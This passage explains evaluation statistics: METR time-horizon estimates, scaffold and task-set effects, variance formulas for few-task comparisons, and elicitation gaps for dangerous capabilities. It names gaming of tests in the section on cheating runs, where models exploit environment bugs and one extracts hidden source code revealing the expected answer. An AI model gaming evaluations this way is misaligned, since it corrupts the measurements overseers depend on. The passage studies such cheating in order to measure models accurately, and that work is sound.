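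| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The average change in time horizon is close to zero (−4%, as a geometric mean), but individual models' horizons typically rose or fell by a factor of about 1.6. The effect of the new tasks therefore depended almost entirely on the model, with older models' horizons falling and newer models' rising.

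The choice of tasks can affect METR's best-known result, the time it takes for horizons to double. A task set that halved every horizon would leave the doubling time unchanged, but one that raised newer models' horizons relative to older models' would make progress look faster. After METR added tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR suspects that the added tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

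The new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. This is only weak evidence that the estimates are robust to the choice of tasks, because the intervals show how much they would vary with an entirely new selection of tasks, and the two sets share 155 tasks, 102 of them unrevised.

Smaller changes to the task set can have large effects too. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. When METR left these out, most horizons moved by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came mainly from removing RE-Bench, which has only five tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed 0–50% of its runs on four of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 passed 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 may just be good at the kind of optimisation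 problem in RE-Bench.

While evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR found seven tasks that models seemed to be failing unfairly. Removing them raised that model's horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. It raised GPT-5's by about as much, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR also measured time horizons outside software in 2025. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer through its visual display were 40 to 100 times shorter (METR, 2026), partly because models perceive images poorly. Growth over time looked similar in other domains, so the choice of domain affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate.

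Measuring a time horizon also requires that longer tasks be harder for models, and some task sets don't meet this condition. SWE-Lancer is a collection of freelance programming jobs, whose pay should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and how often a model succeeded at it. METR's note does not explain why.

Even within software and research, well-specified tasks may give longer horizons than ordinary work. METR found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work. Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would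 predict. Such data cover real work, but staff may give models harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Commercial scaffolds and METR's own

METR runs most models in one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is the simple loop of action and result that Gringras and Starace also used. Before each action in Triframe, one call to the model produces strategic advice, several others propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals to select the best one. Critics suspected that these scaffolds held models back, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex.

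In February 2026 METR compared the time horizons of Opus 4.5 under the Claude Code and ReAct scaffolds, and of GPT-5 under Codex and Triframe. Claude Code gave a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex gave a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant.

A figure near 50% means that the best estimates for Claude Code and ReAct were about equal, while the 14.5% favours Triframe over Codex by roughly one standard error, if the bootstrap differences follow a normal distribution. If that standard error were about 30% of the horizon, the 95% interval would run from Codex being about 27% better to Triframe being more than twice as good. A non-significant difference doesn't show that two scaffolds are equivalent, which would take an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that matters. METR concludes only that the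 commercial scaffolds don't make a huge difference for these two models.

Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run, and its score in Claude Code was still rising near that limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary estimate barely changed. Some of the failures METR found had more to do with the lack of a user, since programmers usually watch and correct Codex and Claude Code but nobody intervenes in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a plan to its last step before it noticed that the solution was poor.

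The scaffold may matter more for an individual model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a preliminary time horizon of under an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold. The two measurements used different task sets, which may explain part of the gap.

METR also chooses a scaffold for each model after testing on a small development set. Preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using the same scaffold for both would handicap one of them. But when the scaffolds differ, a difference between two published horizons is between combinations of model and scaffold, not between the models alone.

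The cleanest evidence comes from a change of infrastructure. When it introduced the new tasks, METR also moved from its own software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect, which brought slightly different scaffolds and prompts. METR ran three models on both task sets with both kinds of software, giving these horizons in minutes:

| Model | Original tasks, Vivaria | Original tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
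|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the original tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. GPT-4o's horizon fell with both changes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changed. Across all three models, changing the tasks typically shifted the horizon by a factor of about 1.3, and changing the software by about 1.2. These figures include chance differences between runs, but when METR compared results task by task on the original tasks, both GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria.

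### The shape of the curve

The same runs give different horizons when the curve is fitted differently. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program penalized large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR reports that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

A shallow curve lengthens a strong model's horizon because most of the tasks are easy for the model. The curve has to pass through the high success rates on short tasks, and if it falls slowly from there, it reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Very long tasks would correct this, but no task in the set takes more than 30 hours.

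METR demonstrated the effect by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that every run on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success, which is better than the model really did. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A steep curve gives failure on a very easy task a probability near zero, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallow. With those failures removed, the curve could fall more steeply.

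Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen task families, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

Errors in the human times also tend to lengthen the horizons of the strongest models, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60% for frontier models.

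The equation also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but it rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

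### How to count a run that cheats

Sometimes a model passes by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. METR's standard rule is to count such runs as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. METR reports the horizon under both scoring rules, with and without the seven faulty tasks:

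| | All tasks | Without seven faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success | 3 h 48 min | 5 h 15 min |

Counting the cheating as success raises the time horizon by about 41%, and removing the faulty tasks raises it by about 28%. If the two effects multiplied, making both changes would give 4 hours 53 minutes. That is close to the last figure, so the two effects interact little.

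The scoring rule mattered far more in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in ReAct. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. These were the estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
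| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If a cheating run counts as a failure, the model gets no credit for a task it might have solved honestly. Leaving the run out assumes that the remaining runs are representative, but several informative long tasks had no runs left. Counting it as a success treats finding a leaked answer as equivalent to doing the work. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting numbers as a robust measurement.

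METR believes that how often the model cheats can also depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. A prompt that explicitly forbids exploits could therefore change the horizon under every one of these rules.

### Too few long tasks

A few runs can move an estimate from 11 hours to more than 270 because very few tasks are long enough to distinguish between strong models. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has human completion times for only five of them. The extra tasks lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

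Suppose one model has a horizon of 16 hours and another of 32, and $\beta$ is 1 for both. On one-hour tasks they would succeed 94% and 97% of the time, a difference of only three points. On twelve-hour tasks the rates would be 57% and 73%, a difference of 16 points. But if a model either always passes or always fails a given task, its average over 31 twelve-hour tasks has a standard error of about nine points, however many times each task is run. Doubling the horizon would then raise the success rate by less than two standard errors.

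In 2025 the same problem arose at shorter task lengths. Frontier models then had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original data had only 14 tasks in that range. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. For such a model, many bootstrap samples omit, by chance, most of the tasks it fails. The curve then falls little, and the horizon can reach hundreds or thousands of hours, as the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol does.

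METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks can cover work that a program can't check, but people have to score them instead, so the new results differ from the old ones in scoring method as well as task length.

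### Which choice moved the horizon most

Time horizons varied most with the kind of work, differing by a factor of 40 to 100 between software tasks and visual computer use. Within software tasks, the largest single change came from how cheating was scored, which changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by a factor of at least 24. The same choice changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by a factor of only 1.4, and it can't affect a model that never cheats.

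METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in time horizon estimates for models in general, often a factor of two in either direction. Changing the equation mostly had smaller effects. METR found no clear difference between scaffolds for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5, but it tested too few models to show that scaffolds usually matter less than tasks.

We can't calculate how much of the variance each change explains, because METR made the changes one at a time, on different models, as practical needs arose. It tested the curves mainly on Opus 4.6, whose time horizon is especially sensitive to the choice of curve because the model solves most of the tasks, and it examined cheating where it had become a problem. The comparison of Vivaria and Inspect is balanced, but it includes only three models and two similar sets of software. To compare the influences fairly, METR would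 have to run the same models on several task sets in several scaffolds and apply every curve and scoring rule to all the runs.

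## Comparing methods on a few tasks

Someone who has written a new prompt or scaffold usually has a simpler question than METR's, which is whether it is better than the old one. The obvious test is to run both on a handful of tasks and compare their average scores. The reliability of this comparison depends on chance variation in the scores, the number of tasks, and how much the gap between the two methods varies across tasks.

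### The standard error of a difference

Suppose both methods attempt the same $n$ tasks, with $r$ runs each. In the notation of the cross-classified model, the difference between their average scores on task $t$ is

$$D_t = (M_1 - M_2) + \left[(TM)_{t1} - (TM)_{t2}\right] + (\bar\varepsilon_{t1} - \bar\varepsilon_{t2})$$

The overall mean and the task effect are in both scores, so they cancel. What remains is the general difference between the methods, the extent to which this task suits one of them, and chance. The last two parts are each a difference between two independent effects, so their variance is twice that of a single effect. Averaging over $n$ tasks gives the standard error:

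$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\left(\sigma^2_{TM} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon / r\right)}{n}}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error can't fall below $\sqrt{2\sigma^2_{TM}/n}$, and only more tasks can lower that limit.

If each method had its own tasks, the task effects would no longer cancel, and $\sigma^2_T$ would be added to the other two terms inside the brackets. In the earlier example of ranking prompts, the variance components were 400 for tasks, 36 for method by task, and 100 for the residual, where each score is a pass rate over 25 runs. With these components and 20 tasks, the standard error is 3.7 points if the methods share the tasks and 7.3 if they don't.

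Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing differences question by question for this reason, and calls the gain in precision "free". If two sets of question scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example says a third, but the formula gives a half.)

To plan a comparison, an evaluator also needs its power, the probability that the test will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power with the usual 5% rate of false positives, the real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In this example two randomly chosen methods typically differ by about 2.8 points, so the standard error has to be 1 point, and $n$ has to be 2 × (36 + 100), or about 270 tasks. Other numbers of runs give:

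| Runs per task and method | Tasks needed | Total runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,070 | 5,070 |
| 25 | 270 | 6,800 |
| 100 | 120 | 12,200 |
| Unlimited | 72 | – |

Running many tasks once each would be the most efficient design if tasks took no work to create, but someone has to write and check them, and a long agentic task may take days to build.

With five tasks, the standard error is 7.4 points with 25 runs per task and 3.8 points with unlimited runs. Even with unlimited runs, the test would detect a 2.8-point difference only about one time in ten. The same limit applies to psychology experiments in which people respond to words or pictures. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, showed that if the number of stimuli stays fixed, power levels off below 100% no matter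 how many people take part.

Repeated runs are still useful when chance strongly affects the score. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) argues for them because a score based on one answer per question has a high variance. Miller calculates the benefit for a single model whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the average score by a third and six reduce it by five-ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

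Miller warns against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variance. In a true-or-false test with the same even spread, a model at temperature zero always gives its more probable answer, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes zero. This removes the chance variation but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

### One task in four

Methods 1 and 3 in the table of twelve scores illustrate a paired test with very few tasks. Method 3 scored higher than method 1 by 2, 1, 2 and 19 points on tasks A to D, an average of 6. The four differences have a standard deviation of 8.7, and dividing this by the square root of four gives a standard error of 4.3 for the average.

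With so few tasks, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. Student's t-distribution accounts for this by raising the usual multiplier of 1.96 to 3.18 for four differences. The 95% interval runs from about −8 to 20 points, so the data are compatible with method 3 being much better or somewhat worse across the wider population of tasks.

Without task D, the average falls from 6 points to 1.7, but the result becomes statistically significant, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.1, because the three remaining differences (2, 1 and 2 points) are so similar. Including task D raises the average but raises the standard error by a larger factor. An evaluator who dropped task D after seeing the scores could therefore report a significant result, though a much smaller advantage. That choice would be hard to defend unless the task were faulty.

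A sign test counts only which method won each task. Method 3 won all four, but if the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all four one time in eight, so $p$ = 0.125. A two-sided sign test can give a $p$-value below 0.05 only with at least six tasks. The same is true of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size but doesn't use their exact values.

### Many questions in few benchmarks

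When evaluators claim that a method works in general, their sample is the set of benchmarks they tested it on. This sample is often only two or three benchmarks, even when those contain thousands of questions. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) set out this approach for machine learning, taking one pair of scores from each data set and recommending the Wilcoxon test for comparing two methods.

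Miller's opening example shows how the unit changes the conclusion. Two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, take three real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon's lead in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | −3.1 | 2.1 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | −2.7 | 1.7 |

Dreadnought wins two benchmarks out of three, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant. Testing each benchmark separately is right for someone who cares about problems like those in MATH. A claim about mathematics and programming in general rests on just three data points, the score differences on the three benchmarks. A paired test on these gives Galleon an average lead of −1.1 points, with an interval from about −9 to 7. The number of questions, 7,664 in total, has almost no effect on the interval's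 width.

As with models on leaderboards, a method's special strength on one benchmark adds its own term to the error. With $b$ benchmarks and $N$ tasks in total,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{method×benchmark}}}{b} + \frac{\sigma^2_{TM}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{Nr}\right)}$$

Suppose the new component is 9, so a method's result on one benchmark typically differs from its general level by three points. If all 270 tasks come from one benchmark, the standard error is 4.4 points instead of 1. With 27 tasks from each of ten benchmarks, it is 1.7 points.

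*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the winner can depend on which tasks are chosen. It compares more than 55 language models by their scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight data sets that test language understanding. Across the 70 possible selections of four data sets, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three or the top five. The models were mostly variants of one basic design, so many of the gaps between them were probably tiny, and a count of winners doesn't show how far ahead each one was. But researchers often claim progress based on gaps like these.

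Dehghani and colleagues add that in some fields, such as recommender systems, researchers choose their own data sets and can pick ones that favour their method. The standard error doesn't account for this bias, because it is calculated as if the data sets were chosen without regard to the results. Optimisation research has a similar problem. *SELECTOR* (2022) compared algorithms on several established problem collections and found that statistical conclusions from one did not hold on another.

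Treating benchmarks as a random sample is also optimistic, since nobody draws them at random. Siska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that a benchmark's questions are generally not a random sample from the relevant population either, and that this population depends on how someone will use the model.

### 1,500 items and three data sets

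An experiment that collected 702,000 judgments from automated judges clearly shows the difference between items and data sets. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, models that return a choice or a rating with probabilities instead of writing text. The models chose the funnier of two short texts, the more helpful of two answers, or the better of two summaries, and in separate data sets they rated single texts. Agrawal and Mamidi kept the texts the same and varied their presentation, for example by swapping the labels A and B, reversing the order, or stating that previous readers had preferred one option by 80% to 20%.

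Each data set had 1,500 items, enough to pin down most effects within a point or so. The researchers then pooled the effects over the three data sets for each type of judgment. These are some of the changes in the probability of choosing a text, in percentage points:

| Judge and change | Humour | Helpfulness | Summaries | Pooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, label B instead of A | +3.9 | −1.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 (−6.6 to 7.8) |
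| Clef Flash, label B instead of A | −8.6 | −4.7 | +8.2 | −1.7 (−23.6 to 20.2) |
| Jev, first position instead of second | −2.3 | −2.3 | −6.1 | −3.5 (−9.0 to 2.0) |
| Perplexity, endorsement by readers | +27.8 | +19.1 | +22.6 | 23.2 (12.3 to 34.0) |
| Jev, endorsement by readers | +13.5 | +13.7 | +12.7 | 13.4 (12.0 to 14.7) |

With Clef Flash as the judge, label B clearly helps a text in comparisons of summaries and clearly hurts it in comparisons of jokes. Both findings are solid, but they are almost no help in predicting the label's effect in a fourth type of comparison. The pooled interval for Jev's position effect includes zero even though each of the three effects is clearly negative. A simple paired calculation on the three effects (−2.3, −2.3 and −6.1) gives almost the same interval as the researchers' more elaborate method, because the t multiplier for three values is 4.3 and nearly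 all the uncertainty comes from the differences between data sets. For the same reason, using ten times as many jokes and summaries would hardly narrow the interval.

Seven of the 45 pooled effects have intervals that exclude zero, compared with about two expected by chance. Only Jev's response to endorsements passed the correction for multiple testing. The correction was severe because it covered 1,656 tests, so the other six effects aren't necessarily due to chance. Perplexity's endorsement effect is larger than Jev's on all three data sets but less consistent across them, which matters a great deal with so few data sets.

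### Fifteen customer-service tasks

Comparisons of scaffolds tend to use far fewer tasks, because each run is expensive. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* ran three models in all four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, which tests customer service, on the same 15 tasks from an online shop. Each combination had one run per task. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
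|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The largest gap, the 27 points between tool-calling and ReAct for GPT-4o mentioned earlier, amounts to four tasks at 6.7 points each. GPT-4o solved six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with ReAct, and the other seven came out the same way with both. A paired t-test gives an interval from about −12 to 66 points for the gap, and a sign test gives $p$ = 0.29. For the sign test to reach significance at the 5% level, GPT-4o would have had to solve all eight of the tasks that differed with the same scaffold, since a split of seven to one gives $p$ = 0.07.

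The researchers also reran one of the twelve combinations, Sonnet with tool-calling, at temperature zero and without changing anything. It solved 13 tasks instead of 11. This two-task difference was half the largest difference between scaffolds.

They present the results as estimates rather than as a test, and rely mainly on the pattern across the table, where ReAct comes last for all three models. This is reasonable, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because the models all attempted the same 15 tasks. Adding up the three models' sign tests gives 15 changes against ReAct and five in its favour, for which $p$ would be 0.04 if all twenty were independent. But a task that is awkward for ReAct with one model may be awkward for it with every model. A fourth model would add runs but no tasks, so the limit that Westfall, Kenny and Judd described would still apply. The researchers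 also compared the best and worst scaffolds for each model after seeing the scores, which makes a large gap more likely.

They calculate that scaffolds account for 2.9% of the variance in this table and models for 0.8%, and conclude that the method matters more than the model here. They warn that only the order of the two shares is meaningful, but even the order is doubtful. If all 180 results were pure chance, the four scaffolds would account for about 1.7% of the variance on average and the three models for about 1.1%, and either share could easily be higher in a single experiment.

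### When repeated runs agree too much

All these formulas treat repeated runs as independent, so that ten runs reduce the variance due to chance to a tenth. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek (2026) checked whether real results behave this way on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools. They used an equation to predict each system's chance of success from its ability and the task's difficulty. If that chance were exactly right and the runs were independent, the number of successes would follow the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, but the actual results varied more.

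They therefore replaced the binomial with the beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of success for each combination of system and task varies around the predicted value. This makes runs within a combination resemble each other. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two such runs, the variance of a pass rate over $r$ runs is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{r}\,\bigl[1 + (r-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If runs of a task have a correlation of 0.1 and the predicted chance of success is 50%, ten runs give a standard error of 22 percentage points on that task, compared with 16 if the runs were independent. Even an unlimited number of correlated runs would only reduce the standard error to 16 points, the same as ten independent runs.

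Buran and Čadek found that the order of the systems hardly changed under the new equation, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but that the usual methods substantially understate the uncertainty. Claims that one system beats the one ranked next to it may therefore be too strong.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on finding real security flaws in software, reports the same pattern. The beta-binomial version predicted unseen results much better than the binomial one, with an advantage of about seven standard errors. Letting flaws differ in how well they separate strong systems from weak ones brought no clear improvement.

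Instability between runs probably doesn't explain all of this excess. An equation with only ability and difficulty has no term for a task that suits one system. If a system is unusually good at a particular task, its runs on that task will all do better than the equation predicts, and the extra successes will look like a correlation between runs. Part of the excess may therefore be the interaction between system and task. An evaluator who estimates that interaction separately, as in the standard error at the start of this section, should not count it again, but one who leaves it out will overrate the value of repeated runs.

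### Remedies and what they cost

Several statistical methods are meant to give honest margins of error when data are limited. Applied to the four differences of 2, 1, 2 and 19 points, they disagree widely:

| Method | 95% interval in points |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −2.5 to 14.5 |
| Paired t-test | −7.8 to 19.8 |
| Bootstrap that resamples whole tasks | 1.3 to 14.8 |
| Bayesian, expecting differences of about 3 points | −3.7 to 6.2 |
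| Bayesian, expecting differences of about 20 points | −5.1 to 16.2 |

The normal approximation uses the multiplier 1.96 as if the standard deviation were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals are fine for benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually far too narrow for specialised ones with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the extreme case where a system passes all 15 of its tasks, the textbook standard error is zero. The t-test corrects for the uncertain standard deviation with no extra effort, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, which 2, 1, 2 and 19 plainly are not.

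Resampling whole tasks avoids that assumption, and METR uses a version of it with about 80 task families. With only four tasks, the method fails badly. Every resample draws only from the same four positive numbers, so the average can't fall below 1 and the interval must exclude zero. A bootstrap can't represent tasks unlike those in the sample, and a sample of four leaves out most of the population.

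The Bayesian intervals come from a simplified hierarchical model that takes the component of 63.3 for interaction and chance as known. Under the first prior, methods rarely differ by more than a few points, so most of the six-point lead is attributed to luck and the estimate of the real difference is about one point. Under the second, the estimate stays near six. Four tasks are too few to show which prior is right, so a careful analyst would report both results. The first, narrower prior is still useful if it is based on data, such as earlier comparisons of similar prompts.

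Clustered standard errors deal with a different problem, questions that belong together. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller computed standard errors with and without an adjustment for such groups, using results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
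|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

By this measure, the 9,622 questions in DROP give about as much information as a thousand independent ones. The adjustment needs no extra runs and also works for paired differences, but the evaluator has to know which questions belong together. Siska and colleagues found that performance is also correlated across questions with similar meanings and questions that trigger the same common failure, which a benchmark's documentation may not mark as a group. Allowing for these correlations changed the ranking of models on major benchmarks. The adjustment also needs many clusters, so treating three benchmarks as three clusters brings back the problem of estimating a variance from three numbers.

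A leave-one-task-out check repeats the comparison without each task in turn. For methods 1 and 3, the lead is 7.3 points without task A, 7.7 without B, 7.3 without C and 1.7 without D, which shows how much it depends on task D. The check takes little enough effort to do every time, but it can show only how much the result depends on the tasks in the sample. Agrawal and Mamidi ran the same check on their pooled effects from three data sets. Leaving one out gives a t multiplier of 12.7, which makes the intervals too wide to confirm much, so the check is more useful for seeing how far the estimate moves.

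None of these methods adds information about new tasks. When an evaluator can run only a few tasks, careful selection may help. Ndzomga compared the medium-difficulty subsets described earlier with random ones. Random subsets usually reproduced the full ranking fairly well, but their rank correlation with it fell as low as −0.19 on SciCode and 0.54 on Online-Mind2Web. For medium-difficulty subsets, the lowest correlation was 0.56, again on SciCode, and on benchmarks with enough such tasks the correlation stayed above 0.87. But tasks that separate systems well will show larger gaps than ordinary tasks, so the score difference on such a subset is a poor estimate of the difference users would notice.

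### When a few tasks are enough

A few tasks can be enough when the effect is large and consistent. If method 3 had led by 18, 19, 20 and 19 points on the four tasks, the interval would run from about 18 to 20, and further tasks would not be worth the money for most purposes. Jev's response to endorsements is a real example, with effects within a point of each other on three data sets. The tasks must, however, differ in the ways that the claim covers. Four spreadsheets with different numbers in them would also give consistent results, but would show only that the method is good with spreadsheets.

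A few tasks are also enough when the claim is about those tasks alone. A company that wants to automate four particular reports every week doesn't need its results to generalise to other tasks. For that company, the interaction with task D is a real benefit, and the only uncertainty left is chance variation between runs. It should spend its whole budget on repeated runs, whereas someone testing a general-purpose prompt should spend theirs on more tasks.

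Finally, some claims need only one good example. The mango lists proved that a harmless-looking change of wording can alter a model's accuracy by more than the margin of error, and the sharp reversal in Clef Flash's preference for label B refutes the idea that a judge's label bias always points the same way. For claims like these, one or two tasks with many runs are better evidence than a hundred tasks with one run each, because the result on those tasks has to be beyond doubt.

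## Measuring the best a model can do

One successful example is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. If a model can carry out a cyberattack with one scaffold but fails with nine others, an attacker will use the one that works. An evaluator who averages over all ten would report a low score and miss the danger. This is the main objection to treating elicitation methods as a random sample, as the formulas for ranking models do.

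### Average or maximum

Suppose two models have these pass rates with three scaffolds (the numbers are invented):

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 52 | 54 | 52 | 54 |
| Model B | 15 | 35 | 70 | 40 | 70 |

Model A is 12 points better on average, but model B is 16 points better at its best. The average is useful to someone who doesn't know which scaffold they will have to use. A government that worries about misuse needs to know the maximum. For that purpose, model B's scores of 15 and 35 are poor measurements of what it can do, and averaging them with its 70 makes the estimate worse.

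Let $\theta_m$ be a model's average score with method $m$ across all the tasks the claim covers, and let $A$ be the set of methods that the people in question could use. The elicitation gap is then

$$\max_{m \in A}\theta_m - \theta_{\text{used}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{used}}$ is the average for the evaluator's own method. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* takes this view of dangerous capabilities and aims to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

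Nobody can try every method, and people will invent new ones after the evaluation. The best score an evaluator finds is therefore a lower bound on the best the model can do, apart from measurement error. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a method the evaluator didn't try. It helps to say whose methods are in $A$. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power, so an amateur's maximum score with a given model is lower than a well-funded team's.

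Comparisons between models still need comparable effort. If the evaluator had tried all three scaffolds on model A but only the first two on model B, the maxima would be 54 and 35, and the wrong model would look more capable. Real evaluations have this problem too. Starace notes that METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of their models and less on the others. Evaluators can use different scaffolds and still match effort by the number of methods tried, staff time or budget, but these rules can give different rankings.

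### How large the gap has been

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their own simple scaffold, where it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold had two command shells and a file editor, and it stopped each run after 50 messages or two million tokens. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The best public scaffolds typically give a model more freedom or more computation, and many are also tailored to the benchmark, for example with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

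They expected a smaller gap between low and high elicitation on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They forecast that leading models in January 2026 would score 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high, compared with 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. They thought this was probably because people had put far less work into scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap between known methods can therefore mean that a model is easy to elicit, or that few people have tried to find better methods.

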